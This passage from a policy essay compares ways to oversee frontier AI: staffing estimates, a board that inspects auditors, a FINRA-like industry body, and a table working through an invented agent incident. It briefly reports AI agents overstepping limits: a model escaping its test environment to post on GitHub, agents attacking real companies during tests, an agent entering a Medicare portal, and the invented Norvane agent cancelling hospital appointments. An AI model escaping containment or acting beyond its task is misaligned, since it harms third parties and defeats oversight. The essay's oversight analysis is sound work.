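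The study makes supervising private auditors look much cheaper than it is. It finds that fewer than 30 public staff would be enough for company accounts. But it counts only two officials at the SEC, who deal with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and leaves out the hundreds of people at the PCAOB who inspect the auditors. A government that budgeted for 30 people would be badly understaffed.

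### What has changed since 2024

Stein and colleagues thought black-box tests, in which the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs, suitable for private firms partly because they reveal little sensitive information. In 2026, however, agents attacked real companies and people during outside tests, and the British institute had to pause its riskiest cyber work. Black-box testers may now need a secure facility. The government should probably do the most dangerous of these tests itself, or inspect the private laboratories that do them.

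Their staffing figures are also based on someone examining each new model or major update. This works poorly for agents that run for hours or days. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI said in July that its existing evaluations had missed some of the risks of such agents. One unreleased model spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment so that it could post a result on GitHub, a website for sharing code. OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor an agent's whole task, because a series of harmless-looking steps could add up to something harmful. To check this monitoring, an outside body would need year-round access and more staff than the study allowed for.

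The study also relied on AI safety institutes to do much of the public work. Britain's institute has grown, but the American one has had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months in the job, and Kahn reports that the administration had dropped its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic. If the administration rejects people for having worked at a developer, it will struggle to find anyone who can lead the deepest tests.

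Finally, the estimate assumes industry revenue of $25 billion, and the industry has since outgrown that figure. At $100 billion, the aviation comparison would give nearly 2,900 staff, which seems too many for a handful of developers. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits. The number of models and the length of each test would be better guides.

### A public board that inspects the auditors

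If private firms do some of the auditing, somebody has to check their work. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Those companies and brokers fund it through fees, and the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. Its staff check a selection of each firm's audits to see whether the auditor collected enough evidence to support its opinion. If the auditor didn't, the company's accounts may still be correct. A similar board for AI could find that an auditor had tested a model too little without having to decide whether the model was safe.

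The PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection, so its record is unusually easy to follow. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies among the four largest firms rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. It fell to 8% in 2025.

That last figure could mean that the firms improved or that the inspectors became more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), from Columbia Law School, leans towards leniency. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%, and the odds that chance alone explains the drop from 2024 are about 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB had published a study of the previous year's improvement but offered no explanation for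 this much larger one. The dates on the four firms' reports were also spread over nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four reports had the same date. This could mean that some firms had persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings.

The article admits this is speculation, and there is some evidence against it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about a third of the audits they checked at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that they also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined. The inspectors may still have gone easier on the most influential firms, but outsiders can't tell, because the law keeps draft reports and the firms' objections secret. An AI board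 could avoid this problem by publishing a reason whenever it removed one of its inspectors' findings.

The suspicion arose partly because politicians had weakened the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. In June 2026 the new board proposed to drop a rule that the largest auditors must have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that by August the board was planning to close its office for investors. The PCAOB is still a large body, though. In November it approved a five-year plan and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, according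 to Umesh (2026) in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

An AI board would have far fewer audits to inspect. With half a dozen frontier developers each audited once a year, it could repeat part of every audit instead of relying on a sample. But it would have to recruit its inspectors from the same small group as the auditors.

Inspectors also need a standard to judge the auditors against. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed standards can do harm, because they soon go out of date and nobody has the job of withdrawing them. For example, developers of early chatbots didn't test whether their models could carry out long projects. In 2023 outsiders released AutoGPT, a program that linked several copies of a model to attempt such projects. Manheim and colleagues therefore want a permanent board that keeps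 revising the auditors' methods and answers new questions, much as the American accounting standards board does.

The board would give guidance, and governments would decide what to require. The board would tell auditors to examine how a company builds its models as well as the finished product. Auditors would also report a dangerous fault even if the developer had fixed it before release. This is a good rule because a developer that relies on auditors to find its mistakes may have left others that the auditors missed.

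Manheim and colleagues want developers, auditors and governments to set up the board together. Involving developers would make them more likely to cooperate, but it would also give them an early chance to weaken the methods. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board alone would not solve the problem of capture. It would work best alongside inspectors with legal powers, and the PCAOB does both jobs.

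### An industry-funded body under government supervision

The most prominent American proposal of 2026 would have a body funded by developers test their models. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that the SEC supervises, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could release it in the United States. The board would include independent experts, and the body might revise its tests every three months.

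The idea quickly attracted support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree that outsiders should examine frontier models before public release. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration considered a plan of this kind. Hassabis hoped the body would be working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But by late August a draft executive order to create the body had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

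The best argument for such a body is that it could pay salaries close to those at the developers and buy enough computing power for large tests, without asking Congress for money every year. A voluntary scheme could also start before Congress passed a law. David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House and generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation.

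Critics point to FINRA's record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of a few million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA can also label risky firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year it had this power. SLCG, a consultancy, found at least 13 firms that it thought qualified.

An AI version of FINRA would probably be more vulnerable to pressure from its members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without losing much of its income. If six developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget, and two acting together could threaten to withhold a third. Compulsory fees would reduce this risk, as long as the government set them.

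The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests that industry could help pay for shared testing equipment, but that only neutral funders should pay for the work of defining "safe". This would protect the most important decision from industry influence. The article also warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a problem FINRA does not face with stockbrokers' records.

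Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wants a clear timetable for making the scheme compulsory. In a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises, Steele (2026) argues that a self-regulatory body could be only one part of AI regulation. Frazier would have CAISI decide which models count as frontier models and set the minimum standard for private tests.

Like any check made only before release, Hassabis's plan would also miss internal agents such as the one that entered the Medicare portal.

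### One invented incident, three designs

An example makes it easier to compare these arrangements. The following incident is invented, and so are the company and the staff numbers.

Suppose that on a Monday, an internal AI agent at a developer called Norvane is researching hospital waiting times when it breaks into a hospital group's booking system and cancels 4,000 appointments. Nobody dies, and Norvane's monitoring catches the agent that afternoon. Paying customers use the same model, so shutting it down completely would be expensive. The law requires Norvane to report the incident within 24 hours and keep its logs.

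| | Regulator alone | State-contracted auditor alone | Regulator directing contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time: who can halt the model? | The regulator or Norvane | Norvane | The regulator or Norvane |
| First day: who is told? | The hospitals and the regulator | The hospitals and a ministry, which calls the auditor | The hospitals and the regulator, which calls the auditor |
| First day: who enters? | Two inspectors | Nobody | Two inspectors |
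| First day: what can they demand? | Logs and a copy of the model | Nothing yet | Logs and a copy of the model |
| First day: what is published? | A short notice | A short notice | A short notice |
| First week: who is told? | Other developers | Other developers, if Norvane agrees | Other developers |
| First week: who enters? | Eight inspectors | Ten auditors, from Friday | Two inspectors, joined by ten auditors on Thursday |
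| First week: what can they demand? | All records, interviews and tests of the model | Whatever Norvane agrees to provide | All records, interviews and tests; officials sign the demands |
| First week: what is published? | Any order limiting the model | Nothing | Any order, and the auditors' instructions |
| First three months: who is told? | Legislators | The minister | Legislators |
| First three months: who enters? | Inspectors, still running tests | Nobody, as the contract has ended | Inspectors, to check the repair |
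| First three months: what can they demand? | More evidence and a repair | Nothing more | More evidence and a repair |
| First three months: what is published? | An interim report | The auditors' report, if the ministry agrees | The auditors' report and the regulator's decision |

The regulator working alone acts fastest. On Tuesday it can cut the model off from outside systems and let customers keep using it for everything else. But it has only eight people who can read an agent's logs, and they would have to drop their other work to investigate. It may also have approved Norvane's safeguards the previous spring, in which case it would partly be investigating its own mistake.

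The auditor hired by the ministry brings more experts and had no part in approving the safeguards. It loses most of the first week while officials negotiate its access with Norvane's lawyers. Even if it finds on the tenth day that other agents are doing the same thing, it can only tell the ministry, which can only ask Norvane to stop them. A law giving the auditor a right to evidence would avoid much of the delay, but an official would still need the power to halt the model.

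In the combined design, the regulator's inspectors secure the evidence and restrict the model on Tuesday, and the private auditors then do most of the analysis. The FCA already directs outside experts in a similar way through its section 166 reviews. The combined design does best here largely because the regulator has few suitable experts. A regulator with 100 of them would gain much less from contractors, except when it needed someone else to examine its own decisions.

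### The costs of a mixed system

Mixing the two can make it unclear who is responsible. Suppose that on day 20 the auditors tell the regulator they have found no sign of further break-ins, and it lifts the limits on Norvane's model. Ten days later another agent breaks into a bank's systems. The regulator blames the auditors, though it had asked them only about the first agent. The law could make it harder to shift blame in this way by requiring the regulator to list, whenever it lifts a limit, what nobody has yet tested.

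Norvane may also have to answer the same questions several times. The police, the privacy regulator, the health ministry and the national cyber agency would all have good reason to investigate. If each sent its own experts, the few engineers who understand the agent could spend weeks explaining the same logs instead of repairing the fault. One public body could take the lead, keep a single copy of the evidence and arrange joint interviews. Frazier's network of specialised testing bodies would need a similar arrangement for routine work, since one model can pose both cyber and biological risks.

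Loss of skill takes longer to appear than the other drawbacks of outsourcing. A regulator that hands every investigation to contractors will gradually turn its investigators into contract managers, who will find it harder to notice a weak report. Stein and colleagues advise public institutes to build their expertise by doing audits themselves. They also warn that the private firms that learn most from their access may not share what they learn, so the regulator needs a right to see the auditors' evidence as well as the developer's.

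The regulator could therefore keep perhaps one investigation in four for its own staff, and have them repeat part of the contractor's work on some of the others. The state would then pay twice for the same tests. A finance ministry looking for savings would probably call that waste, so the legislature should protect the funding for this work in the regulator's budget.
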